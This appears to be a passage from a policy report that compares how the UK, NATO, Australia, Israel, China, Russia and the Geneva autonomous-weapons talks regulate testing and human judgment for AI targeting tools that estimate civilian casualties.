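The system is also young, and outsiders can see only part of it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describes the new officers as "in the foothills of this journey", still working out how to fit the checks into existing reporting and how to find staff for them. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, another page of the online guide. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether a tool that often misses people under roofs would get a high risk rating.

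### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web will probably be the first big test of the British approach. The government announced this network in its 2025 defence review, with more than £1 billion of funding and a target date of 2027. It is supposed to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed services, so that a drone flown by one service can find a target for another service's aircraft or missile.

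Human Rights Watch reports that the British army tried Project ASGARD, a targeting prototype, in a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, only about four months after awarding the contracts. Its promoters said it could cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes, and presented this as a way to double the army's lethality. People reportedly still approve the attacks, though officials have not ruled out more autonomy later. Speed and lethality measure effects on the enemy. To learn about the risk to civilians, the organizers of the exercise would also have had to count how many simulated bystanders the system and its users failed to identify.

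JSP 936 is harder to apply to a network like this than to a single program. Suppose the army approves a detection model for finding vehicles, with a human check on every detection. The network then passes the model's output to an air force planner, who uses it to decide whether anyone is near a target. The army's officer approved only the first use, and the air force's officer may not know about the second. The risk assessment would have to cover each new use of the information, and someone would need authority over the whole network. JSP 936 is broad enough to allow both, since it covers all defence AI, but the ministry would have to put them in place before 2027.

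### NATO, Australia and Israel

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They repeat much of the American vocabulary, including "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and testing within well-defined uses over a system's whole life. They also call for applications that people can understand, trace, and switch off if something goes wrong. No separate principle deals with civilians. Each member state applies the principles to its own forces, so two allies that use NATO's version of Maven in the same headquarters could require different amounts of checking before they accept its output.

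Australia has tended to describe human control as a series of steps instead of a single moment of approval. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, its officials traced control from design and testing through operator training and targeting orders to a review after use. This approach suits casualty estimation because mistakes can enter at every step. The subtitle of the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) similarly refers to responsible use "at all stages of the technology lifecycle".

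Israel has published less about its rules, although it has more recent experience of AI in targeting than almost any other country. In 2024 its military said that its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently. They also require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm and military advantage of each strike, using several methods and sources. If officers follow it, this second requirement is stricter than most of the texts above because it covers the estimate of civilian harm itself. Disputed accounts of 20-second reviews of Lavender's output suggest that they may not.

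Human Rights Watch documented four digital tools that Israeli forces used in Gaza and concluded that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. One used mobile phone signals to monitor how many people had left parts of northern Gaza. This is close to a casualty estimate, because planners expect fewer deaths in a district they believe is empty. People whose phones were lost, broken or out of power would have appeared to have left.

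| Source | Testing | Training | Human judgment | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Rigorous, in defined uses, over the whole life cycle | For users and approvers, including on automation bias | "Appropriate care" | States should consider using AI to protect them |
| British principles and JSP 936 | Systems must be demonstrably reliable | Relevant people must understand systems and outputs | Named officers and defined means of control | Part of the assessment of harm to people |
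| NATO principles | In defined uses, over the whole life cycle | No separate principle | "Judgment and care" and clear responsibility | No separate principle |
| Australian paper, 2019 | A step before forces accept a weapon | A step before they use it | Control at every step | Through targeting rules and orders |
| Israel's stated rules | No standard apparently published | No standard apparently published | Independent examination by an analyst | Individual assessment for each strike |

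None of these texts sets an error rate or a minimum time for review. Like the noncombatant clause, they let the armed force decide what counts as enough.

### China and Russia

China has called for human control of weapons but has proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous ones. In a 2021 position paper, it called for military AI to comply with the law of war, remain under human control and cause as few civilian casualties as possible. The next year it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with features such as killing indiscriminately, evolving by themselves and being impossible for a human to stop. Almost no weapon that an army would want to buy fits this description. China does not appear to have published what testing or training it requires for software that estimates civilian harm.

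Russia argues that existing law governs autonomous weapons and opposes any new binding measure. It voted against the December 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. China abstained on the first and was not among the ten countries that opposed the second or abstained on it. These votes are weak evidence of how either army checks its targets, but they show that China is more willing than Russia to discuss the subject, perhaps because a general commitment to human control would restrict it so little.

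### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2017 a group of government experts in Geneva has debated whether autonomous weapons need new rules. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), does not cover a program that counts people for an analyst. The talks are still relevant to casualty estimates because they are where states have argued longest about how much human judgment the law of war requires.

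By 2025 most states in the group supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The chair had introduced it as a compromise between states that wanted "meaningful human control" and states that thought the right amount of human involvement depended on the situation. Bruun and colleagues report that the phrase did not settle whether the law of war already requires such control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that it does, if only implicitly. The United States regards control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply, but not as a legal duty. India and Israel questioned whether the phrase would apply to design and deployment as well as use.

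In September 2025, 42 states (39 parties to the treaty and three observers) said in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) that the draft was ready for negotiation. The statement welcomes "growing convergence" around the compromise phrase and does not mention "meaningful human control", which campaigners have long demanded. It leaves open whether the result should be legally binding. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined the statement, but Britain, the United States and Australia did not. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the campaign group Article 36 complained that Britain had not joined.

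The text then lost some of the parts most relevant to testing. An earlier draft had called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked the group in January to restore that sentence, but the group adopted its final report on 4 September without those four qualities. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, and says the text also lost its references to design, development and ethics.

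The deletion of "reliable" is a strange result for the United States, whose own declaration calls for rigorous testing of safety and effectiveness. It is unclear which state objected to which word. But the deletion matters because a person can hardly exercise judgment over a system without knowing how often it is wrong.

In November 2026 the treaty's members met to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol was weakened during the final night. At about 2:00 a.m. it still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 both had been removed. The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

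Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Swiss hosts calling the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable because the experts have a drafting task and a deadline, but any state that blocked a treaty this year can block it again in 2028.

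### Where "appropriate" and "meaningful" would lead to different decisions

The choice between these words could change what happens in an operations room. In a hypothetical case, a missile launcher stops beside an apartment block and will probably leave within five minutes. A model estimates from phone data and images that a strike would kill or injure three civilians. The model did well in tests on similar buildings, but the analyst sees only its estimate and a confidence score because the underlying evidence will not load. The standard density table would give an estimate of 60. Her commander may approve strikes with up to ten expected civilian casualties.

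A staff that has to use "appropriate" judgment can consider the urgency and the test results. It could reasonably decide that five minutes is only enough time for a plausibility check, that many residents have fled, and that three is a credible figure. The commander may then approve the strike himself.

"Meaningful" control sets a minimum that stays the same however little time is available. Human Rights Watch wants decisions on the use of force to be deliberative and informed, and systems to stay within their users' cognitive limits. Under this standard, the analyst cannot adopt the model's figure because she cannot examine the evidence. She enters 60, and the decision goes to a higher level of command, which may not answer before the launcher drives off.

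Neither result is obviously right. If the model is correct, following the stricter standard may let a missile hit a city to protect people who had already left. If the model counted only people with working phones, following the looser standard may kill dozens. With two days to plan the strike, the difference would largely disappear, because the analyst could examine the evidence and send a second drone.

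The compromise phrase would not settle this case, because a commander could cite "context" to justify the quick check and a critic could answer that seeing only a number is not "control". Human Rights Watch accepted in its January statement that how a text describes human control matters more than which term it uses. For casualty estimates, a rule that an analyst may not lower the standard figure without seeing the evidence would be more useful than either adjective. It would also let her act on the model's estimate immediately when it gives a higher number of people than the table.

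### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Separate, much newer talks cover software that supports human decisions. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, held first in The Hague in 2023 and then in Seoul in 2024. The third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, recommended that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail and document decisions so that accountability can be traced. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states represented signed. The United States and China did not. About 60 states had endorsed the Seoul text.

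The United Nations has moved slowly as well. When the secretary-general asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, 31 member states replied. A year earlier, states made 73 submissions in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states have less developed positions on the wider subject. The secretary-general's report of June 2025 recommended a dedicated process for that subject.

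The first step was a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed Maven's role in Iran and warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed that they should hold more talks, but on little else. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could grow into a permanent forum, but that this is unlikely to be easy while the great powers are reluctant to write common rules.

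Alongside its call for a moratorium, Human Rights Watch asked states to develop common good practices for testing, legal review, auditing and review after an attack. This modest idea may have been the most practical one put to the meeting, because states that want to use these tools could take part without first agreeing on a treaty. For instance, they could share a set of staged scenes that include families inside buildings and aid vehicles in convoys, and each state could test its own software on them in private.

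The ICRC holds that the law of war places obligations on people, so AI should support, not replace, the judgments that commanders and their staff have to make. It therefore recommends testing decision-support systems before use, ensuring that users know the systems' limits, and checking outputs against other sources of information. ICRC experts have also argued for slowing decisions down when civilians are at risk, although armed forces usually want AI to speed them up. This advice is fairly consistent with the evidence on automation bias.

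The ICRC goes further on autonomous weapons and would prohibit those that have unpredictable effects or target people. It would restrict all others, for example to places where civilians are not present. Someone must first establish that no civilians are there. If a command used AI to do so, a wrong "none detected" could lead it to send an autonomous weapon into a street where there are civilians. The restriction's protection of civilians would then depend on the rules for such estimates, which the Geneva mandate does not clearly cover.

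### Why some states resist binding rules

Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough. Their argument has some merit, because the duties to distinguish civilians, verify targets and take precautions apply whatever tools an army uses. The strike on the school in Minab raised serious questions under rules written decades before Maven, and a new treaty would not have corrected the outdated database.

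Existing law leaves open how reliable a tool must be and how long a person must spend checking it. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva group, said that some states want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, because present law places duties on states and individuals, not machines (bdnews24, 2026). For casualty estimates, it is less clear what these duties require in practice than who has them. States that consider existing law sufficient could address this by publishing how they apply it, including their test standards and review procedures.

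The United States also prefers voluntary norms because they can change as the technology does. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, it argued that autonomous functions in weapons could reduce civilian harm. A badly written ban might block software that detects a child before a strike. That risk is real for a ban on whole categories of software, but small for a requirement to test it. Voluntary rules, however, can be too easy to abandon. A new administration withdrew the 2024 Framework within two years.

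Russia adds that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against a state's defence interests. Governments may also fear that rivals would cheat, though they say so less openly. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to establish which model produced a casualty estimate or whether an analyst checked it. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty that depends on inspection, but a weaker reason to reject rules that would benefit an army even if its rivals didn't follow them.

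States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere, as others did with the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. According to Jurist, campaigners count 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China or Israel would not bind the forces with the most advanced targeting software, but it could still affect them through their allies. If a NATO member had a legal duty to verify the tools it relied on, its officers would have to ask for Maven's miss rates before accepting a head count from it.
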